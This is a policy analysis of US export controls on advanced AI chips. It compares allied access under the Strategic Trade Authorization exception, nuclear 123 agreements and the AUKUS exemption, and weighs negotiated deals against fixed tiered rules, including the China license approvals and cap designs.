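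The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization in June 2011. The exception allows exports, with conditions, to places that BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) describes as having a "relatively low risk" of unauthorized use. It covers goods that BIS controls, which include many civilian products with military uses and some less sensitive military items.

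The exception uses the same country groups as the chip rules. For close allies in group A:5, exporters can use it in place of a license that BIS requires for any of six reasons, such as national security, regional stability or nuclear nonproliferation. For partners in A:6, it covers only items that BIS controls for national security alone, and BIS excludes some of those. Japanese buyers of AI chips don't need the exception because they don't need a license.

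Before the first shipment, the buyer has to sign what BIS calls a prior consignee statement. The text in the eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, current to August 2026, requires the buyer to:

- Acknowledge that the goods are coming under the exception, and that it knows their export classification
- Agree not to send them to any destination, use or user that US rules prohibit
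- Get the same kind of statement from the next recipient if it passes them on under the exception
- Give the US government its records on request

One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same goods between the same parties. The seller must notify the buyer with each physical shipment and keep a log that matches shipments to statements. Government buyers in the two groups do not have to sign. The certification in the AI Diffusion Rule worked much the same way.

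Military items come with more conditions. They generally must end up with the government of an A:5 country or the United States, and the companies involved must have appeared on an earlier license or other approval. A private buyer must also agree to let US officials check how it uses them. So an exporter cannot use the exception to sell fighter-jet parts to a company the US government has never reviewed.

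The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected exporters to use the exception almost every time it was available, but they did not. Its *Proposed Enhancements and Simplification of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2023) calls the exception "persistently underutilized". In fiscal 2022, 10 percent of the license applications BIS reviewed, and 26 percent of those for military items, were for transactions that already qualified for the exception.

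This is puzzling because an exporter could use the exception the same day and ship any quantity, while a license took about 40 days on average and limited both quantity and value. However, the exception restricts later reexports in a way that a license usually does not. BIS asked companies what else discouraged them from using it. One likely reason is that a license gives the exporter a decision from the government, whereas a company using the exception must judge for itself whether it has met every condition and may face penalties if it is wrong.

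### Nuclear cooperation agreements

An American company cannot export a reactor or its fuel to a country unless that country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires these agreements, so people often call them "123 agreements". Washington negotiates each one separately, but the act sets nine conditions:

1. The partner keeps safeguards on the material and equipment for as long as it has them, even if the agreement ends.
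2. A country without nuclear weapons accepts international safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.
3. The partner does not use the supplies for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its supplies back if such a country tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement.
5. The partner does not pass supplies to anyone else without American consent.
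6. The partner protects nuclear material physically.
7. The partner gets American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material.
8. The United States approves in advance where the partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to material or facilities that the partner produces with sensitive American nuclear technology.

The president can propose an agreement that does not meet all nine requirements, but Congress must then vote to approve it. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect after Congress has had 90 days in session to review it, unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

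A 123 agreement makes nuclear exports possible but does not guarantee any particular sale. An American company still needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ship a reactor. An Australian company using the AUKUS exemption therefore has easier access to eligible goods than a country with a 123 agreement has to reactors.

### The UAE agreement and the Saudi one

The UAE's 2009 agreement went beyond the nine conditions. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for a bomb. The act requires only that a partner get American consent before doing either with American-supplied material. The UAE also adopted the additional protocol, which gives international inspectors more information and wider access to nuclear sites. These terms became known as the "gold standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal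 Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

In return, the United States confirmed in an agreed minute attached to the agreement that the UAE's terms would be no less favorable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If the United States gives one of those countries better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about amending its own agreement.

This clause matters now because of Saudi Arabia. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). The cooperation agreement would last 30 years and give American companies a central role in the kingdom's nuclear program, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. It would also let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and reprocess nuclear waste, according to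 Al-Monitor (2026). The bilateral safeguards take the place of the additional protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*.

The UAE would therefore have good grounds to ask for talks once the Saudi agreement takes effect. The clause requires Washington only to provide details and consult, so the UAE would not automatically gain permission to enrich. It also might not learn all the terms, because the United States has to provide details only as far as its own laws and its agreements with Saudi Arabia allow. The Arms Control Association (2026) thinks unpublished letters probably contain further terms on enrichment.

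The UAE agreement also constrained the Saudi deal politically. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee both said that an agreement with Saudi Arabia had to meet the gold standard. In August 2026 the administration sent Congress an agreement that did not meet it. On December 8 the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). The resolution's Democratic sponsors said they would return to the issue when their party takes control of Congress. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI had expected the agreement to come into force later in December, but warned that the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

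The earlier deal made the later one harder to reach but did not prevent it. Even so, the UAE got more than Saudi Arabia seems to have in its chip agreement. When BIS gave the UAE better terms for AI chips in July 2026, Saudi Arabia could ask for the same, but no published clause entitled it to talks.

### How firm is each kind of access?

| Legal form | Example | How Washington can end it | How Washington can narrow it |
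|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory exception | Strategic Trade Authorization | BIS amends its regulations | BIS removes a country or an item |
| Statutory exemption | AUKUS exemption | Congress repeals it, the president suspends it on grounds listed in the law, or it expires | The State Department excludes more technologies or approves fewer users |
| International agreement | 123 agreements and the defense trade treaties | Washington withdraws under the agreement's terms or breaches it | Regulators refuse particular nuclear licenses, or the governments exclude more arms from the treaties |

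The United States can narrow a regulatory exception even for a close ally, as it did for Canada. Canadian companies had long been able to buy many American arms without a license. In April 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of items from that exemption after what it described as unauthorized exports and reexports. Canada agreed to tighten its export controls, and in 2001 the department significantly expanded the exemption again. Canada lost some of its access for about two years, but it knew why and could fix the problem.

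The president has less freedom to suspend the AUKUS exemption. To suspend it for Australia or Britain, he must certify to Congress either that the country's controls are no longer comparable and vital American interests require a suspension, or that the country has ended its own exemption for the United States. He must also explain what would resolve the problem. A trade dispute like the one that led Washington to suspend its technology memorandum with Britain would not be enough.

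The exemption expires in December 2038, though the law lets the Secretary of State renew it for five years. The State Department could also weaken it by adding to the Excluded Technology List, but it would have to give Congress its reasons.

An international agreement protects the other government more than the buyer. If the United States broke a 123 agreement, the partner government could protest, demand consultations or stop cooperating on other matters. But a foreign utility waiting for a reactor usually could not get a US court to order the sale.

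### How chips differ from arms and reactors

Governments are the final users of most weapons, and nuclear exports go to a small number of heavily regulated operators. AI chips go mainly to private companies, many of which rent them to other private companies. Approving the first 700 AUKUS users took about 15 months. A similar review could cover the owners of large data centers, but a cloud company's customers can change every day.

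Chips are also exported in much larger numbers than reactors. Inspectors can keep track of every reactor in a country, while two Gulf licenses alone covered 70,000 chips. This volume strengthens the case for an exemption, because separate licenses are a heavier burden when buyers order often, but it also makes missing chips harder to notice.

Long agreements suit reactors, which run for decades, but fit chips badly because they improve so quickly. At the pace that Pilz and colleagues found, the performance of leading AI supercomputers would double 20 times over the 15 years of the AUKUS exemption, a roughly millionfold increase. Even if progress were far slower, a limit on computing power that Congress wrote into law in 2026 would soon be out of date.

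Chips also become obsolete, so an ally would need a right that covered later generations. If Washington cut off its supply, the country's existing chips would keep working, but its developers would fall behind within a few years. To grant such a right, Washington would have to promise access to future chips before knowing what they could do.

Remote use of AI chips has no close equivalent in the older systems. Arms-export law covers some transfers in which no object moves, such as an engineer emailing a drawing or giving technical advice. But a customer who rents an AI chip receives neither the chip nor its design, and until November 2026 BIS did not treat the rental as an export. The ninth condition in nuclear law comes closer, because it covers what a partner makes with sensitive American technology. But a trained AI model is harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and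 seal in a container, because a customer can copy the model to another country in minutes.

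## Should allies have access by right, or should they bargain for it?

Allies have a strong claim to know the terms before they spend money on a data center, but a weaker claim to buy chips without any terms. The best arguments for access by right support fixed terms, and the best arguments for bargaining support strict ones, so a government could accept both by setting strict terms and keeping them fixed.

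Each side has powerful supporters. The European Commission and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both argued in early 2025 against limits on how many chips friendly countries could buy. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants allies served ahead of China, and said American and allied companies should be "the recipients of the highest tech first", according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*. The Commerce Department has been the main supporter of bargaining. It named its Gulf agreements as the model for the draft rule of March 2026. Alper and Nellis thought the rule would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments in the United States.

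### What allies contribute

No country can make an advanced AI chip on its own. Besides American design and Taiwanese manufacturing, the chip needs memory, much of which comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. Japan supplies ultra-pure materials and critical machinery, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the circuits. Elcano counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65 percent of the world market.

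Some of these countries have also given up business to support US controls. According to Elcano, ASML had to stop selling advanced machines to China, and South Korean firms restricted memory sales to China and upgrades to their plants there after direct pressure from Washington. These restrictions hurt Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei cannot get the latest AI memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or their American competitor Micron. South Korea has helped to hold back Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and could reasonably object if Washington used Nvidia's chips to extract more from South Korean buyers.

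Supporters of bargaining can reply that the allies weren't doing Washington a favor. ASML and TSMC sell at a profit, US law left them little choice about limiting sales to China, and their governments have their own reasons to worry about Chinese military power. These points weaken the claim that Washington owes the allies something in return, but the companies still lost sales, and allied governments will probably enforce controls better if they think the arrangement is fair.

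The reciprocity argument also covers only some allies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have a good case, but Portugal makes none of the parts listed above. Malaysia, where companies package and test chips, would have some claim, although BIS now treats it as a diversion risk.

Their case is most convincing when chips are scarce. BIS requires exporters seeking case-by-case review to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders, but it does not require the same for allied orders. An exporter could therefore legally supply Tencent, a Chinese company, before a Dutch company, even though TSMC makes the chips with Dutch machines. BIS could prevent this by extending the certification to allied customers, which would give them the priority over Chinese buyers that Mast wants.

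### A data center that needs permission halfway through

Investors complain instead that they have to spend a lot of money on a data center before the chips arrive, which leaves them in a poor position to bargain. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company plans a data center that will cost $10 billion to build and be worth $12 billion when finished. The company must spend $3 billion on land, buildings and power connections before Washington decides on its chip license, and it can't recover any of that money if it gives up. It spends the other $7 billion, mostly on chips, after the decision.

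At the start, the company expects the project to make a profit of $2 billion. Once it has spent the $3 billion, it can spend another $7 billion to get something worth $12 billion, so finishing is worth $5 billion. If Washington then asks for a concession in exchange for the license, the company will accept one that costs it up to $5 billion.

| Concession | Gain from finishing after the first $3 billion | Profit or loss on the whole project |
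|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion profit |
| $2 billion | $3 billion | No profit or loss |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion loss |
| $5 billion | Nothing | $3 billion loss |

A company facing a demand for $4 billion would regret having started, but it would still agree, because it would lose $2 billion by agreeing and $3 billion by abandoning the site.

A sensible company will think about this before it buys any land, and will build only if it expects to concede no more than $2 billion, or 40 percent of the $5 billion. An equal split would be enough to stop the project, because the company would concede $2.5 billion and lose $500 million. If the company doesn't build, Nvidia sells no chips and Washington gets no concession.

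The two sides can solve this by agreeing on terms before construction, when they are bargaining over the original $2 billion. An even split gives Washington $1 billion and leaves the company $1 billion in profit, so the company goes ahead and both are better off than without the project.

This is a good argument for settling terms early, but it does not require the same terms for everyone. A negotiated deal would work if both sides signed it before construction and then kept to it. The advantage of a published rule is that a company can read it without first negotiating with Washington, and can quickly compare the terms for sites in Poland and Thailand.

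Keeping to the terms is the harder part. If Washington can reopen them after the company has spent the $3 billion, they don't protect the company. Published rules have a poor record on this. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before exporters had to comply. In November 2026, operators in Malaysia had three days between the publication of the new rule's text and the date it took effect. A Malaysian operator that finished a building that October, expecting to fill it with chips that needed no license, now has to ask for one. Given that history, a company might prefer a signed contract to a regulation.

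The example also exaggerates the danger in some respects. If the company could sell the site for half of what it had spent, it would concede at most $3.5 billion. If it could delay all but $1 billion of its early spending until it had a license, an even split would cost it $1.5 billion and the company would still start the project, though delay is a disadvantage in a business where chips age quickly. Washington also wants American companies to make sales, and if it demands too much from one investor, others will notice.

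On the other hand, the problem can come back when an operator needs new chips. A data-center building can last for decades, but its chips fall behind within a few years. An operator that got good terms for its first order may have to bargain again for the second, when it already has a finished building and could lose customers.

### What can bargaining win?

The case for bargaining is that a license for scarce chips is valuable, so Washington should get something in return for it. The obvious evidence is the investment that the Gulf states pledged, though it is hard to tell how much of it is new or was pledged in exchange for chips.

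The security concessions are better evidence. G42 divested from Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment while it was seeking American chips. Alper and Nellis report that the Trump administration required Saudi Arabia to give government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. According to Elcano, Israel and the United Arab Emirates also took clear steps away from China and got a place in the American technology coalition in return. An automatic right to chips would have removed one reason to make such changes.

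The same argument is weaker for a country that already has decent export controls and few ties to Chinese suppliers, because Washington has less to ask for. Washington can also bargain with things other than chip access. It was bargaining with tariffs when the European Union promised in August 2025 to adopt American security standards, and EU companies did not need licenses for chips at the time.

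Investment demands can also leave less money for security. In the data-center example, the company can afford to concede $2 billion. If Washington takes all of that as investment in the United States, the company has nothing left for inspectors, customer checks or better locks. The trade-off is not always one for one, because an investment that earns a return costs the company less than its face value. But a negotiator who has to drop some demands may keep a big investment over a customer-screening procedure because it makes a better announcement.

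Washington's leverage depends on whether it would refuse to sell the chips, and pressure from American companies that want the sales makes refusing harder. Elcano interprets the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China as a concession to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. If Nvidia could get sales to China approved, buyers in friendlier countries might expect it to do the same for them, and offer Washington less in return.

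### Allies that leak, and conditions that change

Skeptics of permanent access rights also point out that restricted technology can leak through allied countries. The largest alleged smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia, including Singapore, a close American partner, and a German company has settled a case over unlicensed sales to Huawei. If Washington had promised these countries unconditional access, it would have had trouble responding.

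The November 2026 rule shows the flexibility that BIS wants to keep. Morrison Foerster notes that parts of the rule surprised companies, and that BIS issued it when many predicted intense congressional oversight. BIS could add five countries to its license requirements within days because none of them had a right to access written into American law. If Singapore had an exemption like Australia's under AUKUS, the president would have had to certify specific reasons for suspending it.

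But that delay would have some benefits. Officials who write a rule under political pressure may be responding well to new evidence or acting in haste, and requiring them to state their reasons helps outsiders tell which. Without specific reasons, an outsider can't tell, for example, whether Brazil's situation had changed.

A government also does not need to renegotiate a whole country's access when it finds one bad buyer, as the Super Micro case showed. Leaks are a reason for inspections and for the power to cut off a company quickly, but not for making an honest Singaporean university negotiate.

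Changes in technology are a better reason to avoid permanent promises, because officials can't know what future chips will be able to do. They could instead promise access for a few years at a time. An investor would probably prefer that to an open-ended promise that BIS can withdraw overnight.

### Lists offend people, and so do deals

Published lists cause diplomatic friction because every country can see where it ranks. Poland took its place in the Diffusion Rule's middle group as an insult. A list can cause offense even when it has no legal effect. According to Elcano, the first membership list of Pax Silica visibly shocked India and several Southeast Asian countries. India had expected to be included. Over the previous two years it had signed technology agreements with the United States, Japan and Australia, and it had a memorandum with Micron for an assembly plant. India lost no access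 to chips by being left out, and it joined later.

Case-by-case negotiation can avoid this kind of public ranking. Washington can tell each government that its agreement reflects its particular circumstances, without publishing a list that places Poland below Germany.

But governments compare negotiated deals too, as Saudi Arabia can now compare its own with the UAE's. Saudi Arabia has no standard to ask about, whereas Poland, under the tiered rules, could at least ask which standard it had failed, even if it never got an answer.

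Separate deals also favor richer governments, since a poorer ally may have equally good security but far less to invest in the United States. This would be unfair even if Washington published the required investment in advance. A condition's fairness depends on whether a country can reasonably meet it and whether it relates to the chips. Requiring customs inspections is fairer on both counts than requiring investment from a sovereign wealth fund.

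Small EU countries have another reason to prefer common terms. Elcano reads the US National Security Strategy as treating a fragmented Europe as easier for Washington to manage. If each member had to negotiate for chips on its own, Germany and the Netherlands could offer industries that Washington needs, while Latvia would mostly have to depend on its neighbors' help.

Equal treatment can be unfair as well, because a country that has paid for good customs officers and prosecuted smugglers deserves better terms than one that has ignored the problem. Published standards or a negotiator could reward that effort, but the second country can learn what it should do to catch up only from published standards.

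### Can buyers turn to Huawei?

Microsoft and Oracle warned that the Diffusion Rule would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 those suppliers had almost nothing for customers to switch to. By late 2026 Huawei was making real but small offers abroad.

Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad without a confirmed sale. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best chips because it could not make enough of the better ones. In August 2026 it offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips: 1,408 from its top-end 950 series for training models and 600 for running them. Together they would do roughly the work of a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors.

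The State Department responded to Huawei's offer by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September, and soon afterward Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center based on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). Even if all the money went on chips, it would buy only about 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, too few to use 200 megawatts, so the $1 billion probably does not cover the full site. The project would still be far larger than the one Huawei had offered.

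Malaysia is a closer test of the companies' warning. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the country was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million but had signed nothing. American officials had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere could violate US export rules. No government outside China had yet publicly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

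In September 2026, however, a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent company could still get Nvidia chips without a license. BIS didn't add the requirement until two months later, so Malaysia was considering Huawei while American chips were legally easy to buy. It may have feared restrictions, since Washington had been pressing it about smuggling since early 2025, or it may have wanted a second supplier for other reasons. Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear which. The new license requirement gives Malaysia another reason to look at Huawei, but it came too late to have caused the original interest.

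Huawei's main difficulty is supply. Later that month it shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one data center, according to The Straits Times. That is about 80 times the number Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei had also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. Leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips more for running them.

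Huawei can rent computing power to foreign customers without exporting the chips. In November, it and several other Chinese companies opened a $150 million cluster of 950DT chips in a southern Chinese city for customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business began selling Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers at the end of that month. Renting could suit a company that only needs to run a model, but it would not suit a government that wants its own data center to keep its data at home.

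The warning about Chinese suppliers is therefore weak for a country that wants 100,000 advanced chips today, because Huawei would have to divert them from customers in China and they would be slower than Nvidia's. It is stronger for a project the size of Malaysia's, whose whole budget would not buy 20,000 H100s. It could also become stronger soon, since Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and another in 2028, each with double the computing power of the one before. In June 2026 the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said it was considering deploying Ascend chips in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Brazil, which has needed US licenses since November, would be an obvious place to try.

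An inferior chip can reduce Washington's leverage even if nobody buys it. In the data-center example, suppose the company could finish its site with Huawei chips for the same $7 billion, but the finished site would be worth only $9 billion. It could then make $2 billion without American permission, so the most it would concede for Nvidia chips falls from $5 billion to $3 billion. That amount would fall further as Huawei's chips improved.

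Case-by-case negotiation gives buyers a reason to talk to Huawei in public. After the Egyptian government received a Chinese bid, the State Department hurried to arrange a better one. An ally that had already ruled out Huawei could not have prompted the same response. If Washington negotiates country by country, it may give priority to governments that threaten to buy elsewhere and leave loyal ones waiting for licenses.

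### 879,000 chips for China

The Commerce Department approved licenses to sell 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast published the figures in November, using his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Between December and May, Commerce was also working on the draft rule that would have required licenses for allies.

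If all the chips approved for sale to China had the computing power of an H200, they would equal about 880,000 H100s. That is more than three times the computing power of the 70,000 GB300s that Commerce licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for 31 percent of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after they had received their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

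The US has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but far fewer seem to have arrived. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee that shipments had begun but had been "very few". Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. Even ten such companies would have received only 100,000, or 11 percent of the approved number. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

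Washington was still willing to sell, which makes the approvals awkward for anyone defending strict conditions on allies. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, summed up the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." He objected that the United States had let Nvidia sell H200s to China for a 25 percent fee while asking its partners to coordinate their export controls.

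Commerce can answer that the China sales were far from automatic. It points to the extra security requirements in its January rule. The rule also limits each product's shipments to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. To send all 879,868 chips under that limit, companies would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers. By contrast, an allied buyer in Germany needed no license in practice while Commerce was approving the China sales, because the draft rule never took effect.

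Elcano also offers a strategic defense. It describes a "moving gap", in which the United States sells China older chips, uses the revenue to develop better ones and stays six to 18 months ahead. Allies would get the newest generation, so it might make sense to ask them for more protection. But the March draft covered virtually all AI accelerators, so a German company buying H200s would have needed a license too.

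The contrast is sharpest for large orders. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were H200s, they would have the computing power of nearly 40,000 GB300s. Under the draft, a German company ordering that many GB300s would have needed formal assurances from the German government. The January rule requires certifications from the exporter and security procedures from the buyer, but no assurances from the Chinese government. Chinese assurances might not be worth much, but that is a reason to refuse the sale rather than to require more of an ally.

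None of this proves that allies should have access by right, since Washington could also become more consistent by refusing China, as Mast's complaint suggests. But the approvals make it harder to believe that Washington's demands on its allies are only about security, and they weaken its position the next time it needs their help. SK Hynix can't sell its latest AI memory to Huawei, while Nvidia had permission to sell Chinese companies an older chip with a great deal of fast memory built in. Washington can reply that Nvidia is giving up sales too, because it may not sell its most advanced chips to China. A South Korean official might accept that, but would probably still want to know whether Nvidia or SK Hynix will get the next exception.

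## How could a tiered regime be designed?

A tiered regime that most allies could accept would qualify countries through a published test, vet the companies that run large data centers, and raise its limits as chips improve. It would cost more to run than a list of trusted countries, because someone would have to assess each government and inspect each large site. Congress is close to enacting new chip rules, but they mainly restrict China and leave most of the design of allied access undecided.

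### Countries, companies, data centers or orders

Sorting by country is the easiest option to administer. One decision about Japan covers every Japanese buyer, and exporters can quickly look up which terms apply. But a careless Japanese company gets the same terms as a careful one.

Sorting by company fixes that, but it requires examining each applicant and then monitoring it, since its owners and customers can change after approval. Sorting by data center applies the rules to the sites that hold the chips. A company may guard one site well and another badly, and an inspector can visit each. The remote-access control of November 2026 works this way, so BIS had to define when several connected sites count as one.

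Sorting by order size offends nobody because it requires no judgment about who is trustworthy, but size is a poor guide to the risk of diversion.

A regime can combine these methods. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to judge applications by destination, quantity and the security measures the buyer accepted. But each added criterion makes the rules harder to follow. Three country groups, three kinds of company and three order sizes make 27 possible sets of terms, and a small exporter would need a lawyer to work out which set applied.

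### Lists and tests

A fixed list is easy to apply but soon goes out of date. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill mainly about chip sales to China, defines an "allied country" as any country in Country Group A on January 1, 2026. BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into that group in July, so it would not qualify. Some senators may want that, since a fixed date stops an administration from adding allies by regulation. But a country that improved its controls in 2027 would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

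A published test would instead be based on things a government can change. It would cover whether the country requires a permit to reexport AI chips, as Malaysia has since July 2025, whether its police can get a data center's customer records, and whether it will let American officials visit a site within a month of asking.

Such a test has to measure enforcement as well as laws, because officials may ignore a permit requirement that parliament has passed. The number of shipments that customs officers open is a better measure than the number of prosecutions, because a country with no smuggling cases may have no smugglers or may not be looking for them. A government could still inflate the number of inspections by choosing shipments that are easy to inspect.

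Washington might also dislike the test's results. A close ally could fail, and a country with friendly ties to Beijing could pass. If officials quietly overrule the test whenever that happens, the tiers are in effect a list of countries they have picked. They could keep the power to overrule the test but publish each use with a reason, so the country would at least know whether better customs work would help.

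### Should a subsidiary take its parent's status?

A rule based only on the buyer's location leaves a loophole for foreign subsidiaries, but also considering where the parent company is headquartered can penalize a well-run data center in an allied country.

Neither method accounts for minority shareholders. A company headquartered in London has no Chinese parent even if a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) adds an ownership limit for American companies that want special status. No more than 10 percent of such a company's ultimate ownership may belong, directly or indirectly, to "any entity" based in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela).

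Applying the limit requires calculating indirect holdings. A Chinese firm that owns 40 percent of a fund, which in turn owns 20 percent of the cloud company, indirectly holds 8 percent and is under the limit. If regulators read "any entity" to mean each investor separately, three unconnected Chinese investors could hold 9 percent each, or 27 percent together. Adding up all such holdings would close this gap, but a publicly traded company may not know who owns all its shares.

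A reasonable compromise is to judge a buyer by the country where it builds its data centers, unless its parent company is in an arms-embargoed country, in which case the parent's status applies automatically. A company from a country with weak controls could then gain the status of a country with strong ones by building there, but that is tolerable if the host country inspects the data centers.

### What happens to a cap when chips improve

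Suppose Washington wants to limit a country to 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, or 3.8 times an H100's. Washington could write the limit as 10,000 chips, as 600 million TPP, or as 10 percent of the world's leading cluster, which in this example has 100,000 GB300s. At first, all three limits would allow the same hardware.

The next table shows the limits three years later if the best chip is four times as powerful, roughly the improvement from the H100 to the GB300, and the leading cluster is 16 times as powerful. The cluster figure comes from doubling performance every nine months, the pace that Pilz and colleagues measured.

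| Form of the cap | New chips allowed after three years | Computing power (million TPP) | Share of the leading cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 2,400 | 2.5 percent |
| 600 million TPP | 2,500 | 600 | 0.6 percent |
| 10 percent of the leading cluster | 40,000 | 9,600 | 10 percent |

The fixed TPP cap has become much tighter for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, but it also allows more capable models than it did at the start. If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given model every year, 600 million TPP can do work in the third year that would have taken 4.8 billion TPP at the start. The cap could therefore be too low to be useful to the country's developers and, at the same time, too high for an official who fears a particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks.

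A cap on the number of chips is easy to check, but it encourages buyers to order the most powerful chips and manufacturers to pack more into each one. In the GB300's generation, Nvidia already joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so regulators would have to keep deciding what counts as one chip.

A cap set as a share of the frontier keeps the country's relative position steady, but it requires measuring the frontier. Companies don't always disclose their largest clusters, and one new site in Texas could change the limit for every country at once. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by publishing a schedule of rising ceilings based on forecasts, though the forecasts may turn out wrong. Officials could also raise a TPP cap once a year in line with the best chip on sale. In the example, this gives 2.4 billion TPP, the same as the chip cap, and avoids disputes over what counts as a chip.

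Congress has considered freezing a different number, the TPP of a single chip. Under the Senate's April 2026 text, the government would have to refuse sales of any data-center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more to countries of concern. That would stop Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, but not the H200, at about 15,800. For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the limit would drop to 4,800, so that Nvidia could not design a new product to fit just under 21,000. Officials could not change these numbers until two years after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy.

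The freeze makes sense against China because its supporters want the gap to grow. A frozen quota for allies would widen the gap with them too, even if nobody intended it.

### Security standards for large and small sites

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require a trusted company's security standards to cover physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips. Repair deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a data center with 100,000 chips will replace some of them every month. A technician can label a working chip as broken and sell it, and the replacement will keep the count of working chips the same.

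Strict standards favor large operators. Suppose guards, monitoring and an annual audit cost $5 million a year for a site of any size. An operator with 100,000 chips would pay $50 per chip each year, while one with 1,000 would pay $5,000, a fifth of the price of an H100 at $25,000. A university would probably rent chips from Microsoft instead of buying its own.

Regulators can reduce the burden by setting lighter requirements for smaller sites, where there is less to steal. They then have to stop operators from splitting a large cluster across small sites to qualify for the lighter requirements.

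### Checking where a chip is

Few inspectors are available to count chips in person. Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that each advanced chip have a built-in location check before export. The website Legis1 reports that the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0. The bill as introduced gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement. An August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year and called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" by then.

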